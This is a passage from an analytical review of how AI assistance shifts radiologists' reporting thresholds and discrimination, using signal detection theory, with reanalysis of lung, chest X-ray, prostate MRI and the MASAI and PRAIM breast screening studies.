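| Detecting cancer through the nodule's risk category | 2 | +3 to +7 | −8 to −6 |
| Sorting nodules by volume | 1 | +20 | −7 |
| Detecting nodules of any size | 2 | +16 to +56 | −3 to +4 |

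When sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise, c must fall. Whether d′ rises depends on the readers' rates without AI. For two of the studies, Geppert and colleagues also estimate how many people with a positive result would have cancer if 0.5% of those screened had it, which allows a rough calculation.

One study compared readings before and after AI was introduced in a Korean screening programme. The estimated share of positive readings that were cancer fell from 5% to 3%. If sensitivity without AI was between 80% and 95%, the false-positive rate was 8% to 9%. On that assumption, the decision criterion c was 0.3 to 0.4 lower with AI, meaning that readers needed less evidence to report a finding, while discrimination (d′) was somewhere between about the same and 0.3 lower. In the other study, 12 American radiologists read 324 scans, and the estimated share fell from 3% to 2%. If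 their sensitivity for cancer without AI was between 50% and 80%, c fell by 0.3 to 0.5 with AI and d′ rose by between almost zero and 0.6. Both studies clearly show a liberal shift, but only the second suggests better discrimination.

Per million people screened, the Korean figures imply 150 more cancers found and 79,600 more people without cancer sent for surveillance or further tests, or about 530 of these people for each extra cancer. The American figures imply 750 more cancers found and 59,700 more people without cancer sent for surveillance or further tests, or about 80 for each extra cancer.

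Geppert and colleagues judged all 11 studies to be at high risk of bias. The Korean programme compared different participants before and after it introduced AI, and the radiologists were not always the same. The American radiologists always read without AI first. Many test sets also contained a lot of nodules, which could make readers more willing to report them even without AI.

Radiologists may report more with AI without having changed their own thresholds. The software often measures nodules as well as finding them. If its measurements are slightly larger than a radiologist's, more nodules pass the size limit for a repeat scan, even though the radiologist applies the same rule. Geppert and colleagues warn that the software's measurements and categories seem to make referral more likely and could change referral thresholds without anyone deciding to. Researchers could separate the effect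 of larger measurements from a change in radiologists' thresholds by giving radiologists the AI's marks but having them measure the nodules by hand.

Later evidence is similar but not uniform. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports that false positives per scan rose with AI in four of the five CT studies that counted them. But in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers in the United States and Japan had significantly higher specificity with AI, meaning a lower rate of false positives, and their sensitivity did not fall.

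### Four commercial systems in Munich

Most of these studies used selected cases, but Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich studied 1,200 consecutive patients who had chest X-rays. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the images five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial systems. They read the cases in random order, with 14 days between sessions, and looked for five abnormalities, including nodules and pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs).

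None of the four systems consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, several combinations of radiologist and system were less accurate than the radiologist alone because false positives increased. Three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident.

More false positives without better accuracy suggest a lower threshold for reporting, at least for those combinations. But five radiologists, four systems and five abnormalities make 100 combinations, and a few would look worse by chance. Lemke and colleagues also judged the answers against the final clinical reports, with CT results where available. If the original radiologist had overlooked a small nodule or thought it too minor to mention, a reader who reported it with AI would be marked as making a false positive. This makes readers look less accurate than they are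 whenever an AI prompts them to report more.

AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* describes radiologists whose sensitivity for nodules rose from 56.7% to 62.9% with AI while their specificity held steady. As with the ultrasound readers, their c fell without a rise in the false-positive rate.

### Why a long list of findings might produce more reports

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray without AI doesn't consciously go through all 127 possible findings. Someone looking for pneumonia may never consider whether there is an old rib fracture, and the study counts not reporting one as a judgment that there is none. An AI that checks for all 127 findings could remind the radiologist to consider them.

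Reminders alone could produce the Harrison.ai pattern. Suppose a radiologist has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.5 for some finding but thinks of it on only 60% of X-rays. Sensitivity is then 41% and the false-positive rate 4.0%, so the formulas give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.0. If the AI makes the radiologist consider the finding every time, sensitivity rises to 69% and the false-positive rate to 6.7%, and the formulas give the true d′ of 2 and c of 0.5. The radiologist appears more discriminating and more liberal, but needs as much evidence as before to report the finding. Reminders could also explain the convergence in disease coverage if the same AI reminded every radiologist of the same findings.

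When a radiologist checks for 127 findings, even a small shift in threshold affects many patients. If the radiologist wrongly reports each absent finding 0.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, 47% of healthy patients get at least one false finding. Lowering the threshold by 0.12 raises the rate per finding to 0.7% and the share of patients to 59%. In practice, findings overlap, so the true shares would be lower, but a study that reports specificity one finding at a time can make a substantial change for patients look trivial.

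The simpler explanation is that the AI reports too much and leads its readers to do the same. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three systems made between 0.065 and 0.147 false detections per examination, compared with 0.002 for human first readers. On CT, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* found 5.28 and 7.97 false positives per scan for two AI systems, compared with 1.61 and 3.56 for two radiologists. *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* found that radiologists using Harrison.ai's system in routine work rejected at least one of its findings in 390 cases and judged that it had missed something in only 13. Not every system overreports this much, however. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports specificities from 58.9% to 98.4% for seven commercial systems looking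 for lung cancer on chest X-rays.

The two explanations differ most clearly for findings that the AI reports less often than the reader does. Readers should report fewer of these if they move toward the AI's threshold, but as many or more if the AI mainly reminds them of things to add. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* gives counts for two young radiologists. With AI, one went from 406 findings to 449 and the other from 452 to 502, while the AI alone reported 730 and a senior radiologist 600. The first radiologist reported an enlarged heart 52 times both with and without AI, although the AI reported it only 43 times. The second reported collapsed lung tissue 89 times alone and 91 times with AI, although the AI reported it 87 times. These comparisons suggest that the radiologists added the AI's findings to their own and seldom removed any. Two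 comparisons are too few to settle the matter, and the counts don't show which additions were right.

The Harrison.ai data would allow a much better test, because the AI has a sensitivity and a specificity for each finding. Researchers could plot the change in the readers' c against the gap between the AI's c and the readers' unaided c. If readers were pulled towards the AI, their c would change more where the gap was larger and not at all where there was no gap. A general push towards reporting would lower c even where the AI was as strict as the readers. Researchers would need to estimate the gap from one half of the cases and the change from the other half. Otherwise, a chance error in the unaided c would affect both numbers and make it look as if the AI had pulled the readers towards it.

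The reanalysis also suggests that the kind of outline the AI draws may affect how often radiologists correctly reject a finding. This result was exploratory, and different findings probably call for different kinds of outline, so the outline's effect is hard to separate from the difficulty of the finding itself. Showing radiologists the same findings with and without outlines would separate the two effects.

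Changing the display would also test the reminder explanation directly. Researchers could keep the AI's threshold for nodules fixed and randomly show some radiologists only the nodule result and others the full list. If the longer list encourages reporting, the second group should over-call more nodules despite seeing the same nodule output. Changing the AI's threshold while keeping the list fixed would measure how far the AI's threshold pulls the readers' own. Tomiyama and colleagues did this on chest X-rays, and the readers' criterion c fell by about as much with the specific setting as with the sensitive one, which supports a general push towards reporting. But even at the specific setting, the AI wrongly flagged nearly half of the patients without nodules or other opacities, so the study doesn't show how a strict AI would affect readers.

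## How far a reader should move the threshold

With AI, readers raised their thresholds in some studies and lowered them in others. To judge whether they moved too far or not far enough, we need to know where the threshold should be. Signal detection theory gives that threshold for a reader who wants to do the least harm on average, given the image, the AI's accuracy, the prevalence of the disease and the harm each kind of error does.

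### Deriving the ideal shift

The calculation is simplest in odds, the number of diseased cases for each healthy one. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio (LR), which is its frequency in diseased cases divided by its frequency in healthy ones. The AI in the first worked example flags 87% of diseased cases and 11% of healthy ones, so its flag has an LR of 0.87 ÷ 0.11, or 7.9. Its all-clear has an LR of 0.13 ÷ 0.89, or 0.146, which cuts the odds to about a seventh.

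The reader's own evidence also has a likelihood ratio. Let x be the strength of that evidence, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the healthy and diseased curves. If the curves are normal and equally wide, the logarithm of that ratio is d′ × x.

The reader should call a case positive when the odds of disease exceed R, the cost of an over-call divided by the cost of an under-call. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the rule is to call the case positive if

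ln(prevalence odds) + ln(LR) + d′x > ln(R)

where LR now refers to the AI's output. Solving for x gives the ideal threshold:

c = [ln(R) − ln(prevalence odds) − ln(LR)] ÷ d′

A reader without AI leaves ln(LR) out of the formula. A reader with AI should therefore move the threshold by ln(LR) ÷ d′, down after a flag and up after an all-clear. A reader with a d′ of 1.5 should lower the threshold by 1.38 for flagged cases and raise it by 1.28 for cleared ones.

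Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, derive equivalent formulas for alarms and other yes-or-no aids, which give the two ideal thresholds for the contingent criterion model. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches the same thresholds by replacing the overall prevalence with the prevalence among flagged or unflagged cases.

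A better reader should move the threshold less, because their own evidence counts for more. With the same AI, a reader with a d′ of 2.8 should move it by only about 0.7 in each direction.

The shift after an alert need not be the same size as the shift after silence. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, a person and an aid each have a d′ of 1, and the aid has a liberal threshold. An alert should then lower the person's threshold by 0.63, while silence should raise it by 1.01, because each alert is less informative when the aid alerts often. In the test set of the nine Dutch radiologists, a flag had an LR of 1.7 and an all-clear had an LR of 0.25, which justifies their stronger response to all-clears.

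If the AI shows a score, each score has its own likelihood ratio. A mark with a score of 10 is evidence against cancer if that score is more common among healthy women than among women with cancer. Readers may therefore be right to find a low-scoring mark reassuring.

### The cost of each kind of error

Prevalence and the relative harm of misses and false alarms determine where the threshold starts, but not how far the AI should move it. Given the Dutch screening programme's estimated d′ of 2.8, its estimated threshold (c) of 0.75 would be ideal if missing a cancer were about 12 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Someone who thought a miss was 50 times as bad would want a lower threshold, with or without AI.

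Prevalence and the relative harm of each type of error also determine whether an observed shift did more good than harm. Among examinations that AI had cleared, the nine Dutch radiologists recalled an average of nine fewer women with cancer and 20 fewer healthy women per session when they had AI. In that test set, the shift was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false recall, a ratio few people would accept.

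But a fifth of the cleared women in the test set had cancer. If only 1% of all the women had cancer, and recall rates for women with and without cancer stayed the same, the shift would avoid about 220 false recalls for each additional missed cancer. The number would be lower in a real clinic, because radiologists there recall far fewer healthy women. Still, a shift that does harm in a test set enriched with cancers can be sensible in a clinic, where cancer is much rarer.

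### Errors that an ideal reader makes

Suppose the reader with a d′ of 1.5 reads 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy cases and makes the ideal shifts of 1.38 and 1.28. Suppose also that misses and false alarms are equally bad. The reader would make the following errors.

| Cases | Number | Errors without AI | Errors with ideal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 870 | 197 | 14 |
| Healthy, cleared | 890 | 202 | 19 |
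| Diseased, cleared | 130 | 29 | 91 |
| Healthy, flagged | 110 | 25 | 81 |
| All | 2,000 | 453 | 205 |

AI more than halves the reader's total errors but triples the errors on cases the AI gets wrong. The reader misses 70% of the diseased cases that the AI cleared, up from 23% without AI. This happens even though the reader reasons correctly and looks just as carefully. Nobody can know in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong, so a reader who benefits from its correct answers must also make more errors when it is wrong.

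More errors on cases the AI wrongly flagged or cleared therefore do not by themselves prove bias. Yet *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. The ideal reader would over-rely heavily by that definition, since it agrees with the AI in 172 of its 205 remaining errors.

The usual definition counts accepting wrong advice as using the AI too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this leads to contradictions. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to use the AI too little, yet most of its errors may come from accepting wrong advice.

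Guo and colleagues propose looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and comparing how often the person follows the AI with how often an ideal decision-maker would. They separately measure the loss from following the AI the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, similarly distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by whether the strategy was sensible.

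By this standard, however, the radiologists who saw results from an invented chest X-ray AI did not move their thresholds too far on average, although many of their errors followed the AI. Their thresholds for cleared and flagged images differed by 1.78. The ideal difference was about 2.1, given the accuracy of the AI's labels and the radiologists' unaided d′ of 1.82, and assuming independent errors. The fall in d′ within flagged and cleared images is better evidence of a problem, because an ideal shift would leave d′ unchanged.

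### When the reader and the AI make the same mistakes

The derivation assumes independent errors, which are unlikely when the reader and the AI look at the same image.

If the AI and the reader had exactly the same evidence, the AI's output would add no information and the ideal shift would be zero. If their evidence partly overlaps and the reader finds an image only slightly suspicious, an AI flag on that image is probably based on weak evidence too. The reader should therefore lower the threshold by less than the AI's overall accuracy would suggest.

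This reasoning holds when the AI is about as good as the reader, but the conclusion can reverse when the AI is much better. The table shows how far a reader with a d′ of 1.5 should ideally lower their threshold after the AI flags a case, when prevalence and the consequences of errors favour neither answer. The correlation measures how closely the reader's evidence and the AI's vary together among patients with the same disease status.

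| Correlation | AI with a d′ of 1.5 | AI with a d′ of 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.3 |

With the better AI, a higher correlation mainly makes the reader's own evidence redundant. The AI's output already reflects most of what the reader can see, plus information the reader misses, so the image would have to look very reassuring to the reader to outweigh a flag.

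A higher correlation between the reader's errors and the AI's reduces the benefit of combining their judgments in either case. A reader who made ideal use of the better AI's full score could reach a d′ of 2.79 if the errors were independent, but only 2.38 if their correlation were 0.5. The AI alone reaches 2.35, so at that correlation the reader would add almost nothing.

### How 227 radiologists used AI probabilities

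*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues (revised November 2025), compares radiologists' judgements with this kind of calculation. For the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

Most of the radiologists (159) each read 60 patients, a different 15 in each condition. Another 33 read all 60 of their patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last two groups, 68 radiologists in all, read the same patients with and without AI, so only their readings can show how AI changed a particular judgement.

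For each possible abnormality, the AI showed a probability instead of a flag. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Collecting both answers separates what the radiologists believed from how much evidence they required before acting, which a single yes-or-no answer cannot do. Agarwal and colleagues judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

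The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI's predicted probability of an abnormality was near zero and fell when that probability was intermediate. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

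To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model with the same structure as the ideal rule:

ln(odds with AI) = b × ln(LR of the AI's prediction) + d × ln(odds from own reading)

An ideal reader would give both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d) a weight of 1, and would calculate the AI's LR given their own reading. (This d is unrelated to d′.) In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight relative to their own. The model also fitted much better when it assumed that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although the two were clearly related.

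Underweighting the AI's prediction cannot alone explain why AI sometimes made the radiologists' decisions worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, changes a decision only when an ideal reader would change it too. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own can move the radiologist in the wrong direction.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and thinks there is a 70% chance that the patient has it, while the AI gives 40%. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure for shadows like this one, the radiologist should become less suspicious, because the lower figure is evidence that this shadow is less worrying than it looks. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent opinion would become more suspicious, because 40% is higher than the 20% average.

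The radiologists' answers fit this explanation. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although the ideal calculation would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how treating the AI as independent would change a radiologist's opinion. Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer (0 or 1), and it averaged 0.22.

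| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than ideal | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, further than ideal | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the lack of any average benefit.

The size of the underweighting is less certain than its existence. In a model that assumed the radiologists took account of the overlap, b was 0.49 instead of 0.26, though both estimates are well below 1. Agarwal and colleagues also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

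### Assigning each case to a radiologist or to AI

Because the radiologists gained so little from seeing the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues argue that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. They calculated which arrangement would cost least for each AI prediction, counting both wrong decisions and the radiologist's time, which they valued at $10 per patient.

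In an estimate based on the radiologists' own choices, the typical radiologist acted as if a false positive were half as bad as a false negative. With that weighting, follow-up is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds one-third.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is expensive enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without AI. The AI would handle cases where its predictions were confident, and radiologists would handle many of the uncertain ones. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions.

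This is a calculation from the experiment's data, and nobody tested it on radiologists. If a hospital sent radiologists only the cases with uncertain AI predictions, they would see a different mix of patients and might learn that every case was doubtful. Their thresholds would probably move, as they do when prevalence changes. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could change radiologists' expectations.

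The recommendation also depends on radiologists continuing to combine the evidence badly. If they could learn to combine it well, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. The participants saw 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, but the experiment did not test whether longer training would help.

### Eight radiologists reading prostate scans

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that radiologists gave AI too little weight, this time on prostate magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Eight radiologists each read 75 cases, 23 of them with significant cancer. They made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and any region it had outlined, and then made a final decision. They were right in 63.2% of readings before seeing the AI's answer and 66.2% afterwards, while the AI alone was right in 69.3%.

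The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of the 600 readings and changed their minds in 37 of these. They switched in 29 of the 109 disagreements where the AI was right and in 8 of the 72 where it was wrong. So they could partly tell good advice from bad, but they usually kept their own answer either way.

The published counts also show how far their thresholds moved.

| AI output | Reading | H | F | d′ | c |
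|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Before AI | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.54 | −0.66 |
| Flagged | After AI | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.64 | −0.80 |
| Cleared | Before AI | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Cleared | After AI | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The threshold fell by 0.14 for flagged cases and rose by 0.23 for cleared ones, while d′ changed little. The AI had cleared only four cancers, so the values for cleared cases are rough. Still, the two shifts total only 0.37, whereas the ideal total would have been about 2.2 if the radiologists' errors had been independent of the AI's. They clearly shared some errors, because c already differed by 0.79 between flagged and cleared cases before anyone saw the AI's output. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so this overlap does not necessarily mean that a small shift was right.

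Whether the radiologists should have followed the AI more often also depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. In 79 readings, they kept a diagnosis of cancer although the AI found none, which caught 16 cancers and caused 63 false alarms. In 65 readings, they kept a diagnosis of no cancer although the AI flagged one, which avoided 48 false alarms and missed 17 cancers.

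If a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, the radiologists should have accepted more all-clears but were right to reject those flags. If a missed cancer is more than four times as bad, they were right to reject the all-clears and should have accepted more flags. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so it cannot show which case applies to real patients.

At least 30 days later, the same radiologists saw how they and the AI had performed, then read 100 cases with the AI's answer shown from the start. They agreed with the AI in 78.4% of readings, slightly more than the 75.5% of final decisions in the first study. But on the 50 cases in both studies, they were right in 64.7% of readings, compared with 65.7% the first time. Telling them that the AI was more accurate did not help them decide when to follow it.

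The AI's advantage is uncertain. In the first study, it got 52 of the 75 cases right, and the radiologists averaged about 47. Chen and colleagues give a confidence interval of 64.7% to 73.8% for the AI's accuracy, but they calculated it as if they had 400 cases. With 75 cases, the interval is roughly 59% to 80%. The radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at only 2.4 out of 5 in a survey, and they may have had better reason to distrust it than the averages suggest.

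### Too little weight on average, and still misled

A reader can give AI too little weight and still follow some of its mistakes, so these results need not conflict with the experiments in which wrong AI output misled radiologists.

The estimates of 0.26 and 0.87 imply a threshold shift about 30% as large as the ideal one for independent errors, or about 0.4 in each direction in the worked example. The reader would miss 36% of the diseased cases that the AI wrongly cleared, compared with 23% without AI and 70% with the ideal shift. Total errors would fall from 453 to about 308, but the ideal shift would reduce them to 205. Researchers would conclude that the AI misled this reader if they examined only the wrongly cleared cases, but that the reader used the AI too little if they compared total errors with the ideal.

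People also adjust too little to differences between AI systems. In the studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually responded too weakly to useful aids but kept responding to aids that gave no information. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* found that people came close to the best possible performance with an aid that was right 60% of the time, because people should give such an aid little weight. A reader who responded moderately to every AI would therefore respond too little to a good system and too much to a poor one, or too much in a test set where researchers had included many of the AI's errors.

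Readers can give wrong advice less weight than right advice only if they have some way to recognise errors. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either does alone only if it makes the AI's answer easy to check. In their example, an AI says a maze has a way out and draws the path, which anyone can follow to check the answer. A box around a suspicious area gives readers a weaker check, and an all-clear gives them none.

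### Objections to the ideal reader as a standard

Radiologists rarely know the likelihood ratio of an AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the ratios in their study by fitting a statistical model to the correct answers, which the participating radiologists never saw. The researchers leave open whether these radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs about the AI. A manufacturer's figures may not hold for a different hospital's patients or scanners, so some caution in relying on the AI is rational.

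Suppose a reader thinks the AI is equally likely to perform as advertised, with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.89, or to flag half of all cases at random. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.2, and the ideal shift for a reader with a d′ of 1.5 falls from 1.38 to 0.54. This reader would look too sceptical to anyone who knew that the AI worked as advertised. The right response would be to learn from local results and gradually shift the threshold further.

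The standard also assumes that the AI's output doesn't change the consequences of an error. Meyer and Kuchar state this assumption and a second one, that the reader and the wider system face the same consequences. Neither assumption is reliable in a hospital. A radiologist who risks being sued for overruling an AI could sensibly use an extra-low threshold after a flag, even though this would be bad for patients.

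The formula also assumes that the reader gathers the same evidence whatever the AI shows. A radiologist who searches less carefully after an all-clear has a lower d′ for those cases, and the formula would then give an even larger shift in threshold. It treats this lower d′ as fixed, when a more careful search might be the better remedy.

There is also disagreement about what counts as the correct answer. Often no definitive test can confirm a finding on a chest X-ray, so Agarwal and colleagues relied on five experts. Their main results held when they changed how they combined the experts' opinions or used only clear-cut cases. But if the experts all made the same mistake, a radiologist who correctly disagreed with them would still count as wrong.

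Finally, the ideal reader minimises average harm, but a hospital may also want a human check to detect a decline in the AI's accuracy. In the worked example, this reader also clears 70% of the diseased cases that the AI clears. That is the best policy while the AI remains accurate, but it gives little protection if an update or a new scanner makes the AI miss more disease. A hospital might reasonably accept more errors today for a reader who would notice such a failure, or it could have some radiologists read a sample of cases without AI.

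## Thresholds in prospective breast screening trials

Three large European studies have tested AI in working breast screening programmes, where radiologists' decisions affect real patients.

The main prospective breast screening trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

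### From the trial's counts to d′ and c

The false positives come from an earlier report on the same women, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The AI arm had 1,110 recalls and 338 cancers among 53,043 women, which leaves 772 false positives. The control arm had 1,027 recalls and 262 cancers among 52,872 women, which leaves 765. The misses are the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI arm (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control arm (1.76 per 1,000).

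| Arm | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | 262 ÷ 355 = 0.738 | 0.0146 | 2.82 | 0.77 |
| AI-supported | 338 ÷ 420 = 0.805 | 0.0147 | 3.04 | 0.66 |

With AI, d′ was 0.22 higher and c was 0.11 lower, with standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.05. As with the clinicians reading lung ultrasound, c was lower because H was higher, not because radiologists recalled more healthy women. Measured from the peak of the healthy curve, the threshold differed between the arms by at most about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. The trial therefore shows neither the large fall in false positives seen at Karolinska nor the rise seen in many chest studies.

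### Four changes in one arm

The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the control arm, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Radiologists in both arms could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

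The AI arm thus differed in the number of readers, the score, the marks and an explicit instruction about whom to recall. A second reader tends to find more cancers but can add false positives, so removing one should lower both H and F. The marks could improve discrimination, while the score and the instruction could move thresholds. The false-positive rates might therefore be equal because single reading lowered the rate and AI raised it by a similar amount. About one recall in six was for a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump, so recall did not depend only on the image. The d′ and c in the table describe two ways of running a screening programme, so neither value of c is an individual radiologist's threshold.

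The same 16 radiologists also read for both arms, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with AI had gradually made them stricter about every mammogram, both arms would have changed and the comparison between them would not have shown it. The false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both arms among the first 80,000 women and 1.2% in both arms among the last 26,000, based on subtracting the counts in the trial's first report from the final ones. This drop may reflect such a drift, but the later women may have differed from the earlier ones, and no radiologists worked entirely without AI for comparison.

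### A bias that the trial tried to create

MASAI's designers wanted the AI to cause an output-dependent shift in radiologists' thresholds. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues expected that radiologists who knew how common cancer was at each score would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. Their interim results for about 40,000 women in the AI arm show how recalls varied with the score.

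| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 440 (1.2%) | 36 | 1.1% |
| 10, except the top 1% | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 6.7% |
| Top 1% | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 15.0% |

The false-positive rate rises by 1.25 on the z scale from the first row to the last. Much of this apparently very large shift may have nothing to do with the AI's influence, because the nine Dutch radiologists' criterion c already differed by 1.18 between flagged and cleared examinations when they read without AI. Measuring the AI's effect in MASAI requires the same table for the control arm, but the trial did not run the AI on those women's mammograms. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that Lång's team is now running it on them to test whether AI reduced false positives at low scores and misses at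 high ones.

Over the whole trial, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction, so they were not simply following the score. Whether they should have recalled more depends on how many of the others had cancer. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. If that were true in MASAI, about 37 of the 82 interval cancers would have been in high-scoring women whom the radiologists cleared, or roughly one in 90 such women. Recalling all of these women would have been hard to justify, but recalling some might have been worthwhile.

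### A "normal" label and a safety net in Germany

PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, used AI software with two features that push radiologists' recall decisions in opposite directions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI. The software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal", which should make radiologists less willing to recall those women. For the most suspicious examinations, it had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. Like old CAD used according to the FDA's rule, the alert could only add positive calls.

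Radiologists overruled both features, with very different results.

| | "Normal" label | Safety-net alert |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Overruled | 8,032 (5.2%) sent to consensus | 1,156 (52%) rejected |
| Recalls | 1,905 after overruling | 541 after accepting |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.0% of recalls) | 204 (38% of recalls) |

Overruling the AI's "normal" label produced 94 false positives for each cancer found. An ideal reader would recall women at the same odds of cancer whatever the AI showed, so this ratio suggests that the radiologists and their consensus panels did not demand enough additional evidence before recalling women whose examinations were labelled "normal". However, only one radiologist used the software for more than half of the women in the AI group, so some of the overruling came from colleagues who couldn't see the label.

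Rejecting half the alerts was not obviously a mistake. At least 9% of the women with an alert had cancer, so recalling all of them would be worthwhile if missing a cancer were more than about ten times as bad as a false recall, and possibly at a lower ratio. That is close to the ratio of 12 at which the Dutch programme's threshold would be ideal. The cancers among the rejected alerts will emerge only in follow-up, which Eisemann and colleagues plan after two to three years.

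Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them for the consensus conference anyway. Still, after adjustment, the AI group had one more cancer detected per 1,000 women than the control group (6.7 compared with 5.7), and the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so most of them probably would have been missed without AI.

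One advantage of PRAIM over MASAI is that the software also scored the control group's mammograms without showing the results. False-positive rates can be calculated from the published counts.

| AI label | Control group, label hidden | AI group | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 1.06% | 1.22% | +0.05 |
| Not "normal" | 5.8% | 7.7% | +0.15 |

Both rates were higher with AI, probably because of which radiologists used it. When Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the pair of radiologists and the AI's label, the overall recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without it). If the radiologists who used AI were more liberal by the same amount on every examination, the gap between the two labels was still 0.1 standard deviations wider with AI. An output-dependent shift would also widen the gap, but this difference is very small compared with the shifts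 found in the laboratory.

The radiologists also chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some decided after seeing the label in their worklist. These radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had better tools for suspicious cases. The statistical adjustment accounted for this in the overall results but not in the raw rates above.

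A "normal" label could also make radiologists miss cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the "normal" examinations, compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. This difference is of borderline statistical significance and has the same selection problem. Radiologists may have searched the "normal" examinations less carefully, since their median reading time was 16 seconds for these and 30 seconds for examinations without a label or an alert. Even if the label caused the entire shortfall of about 16 cancers, the safety net helped radiologists find many more than that.

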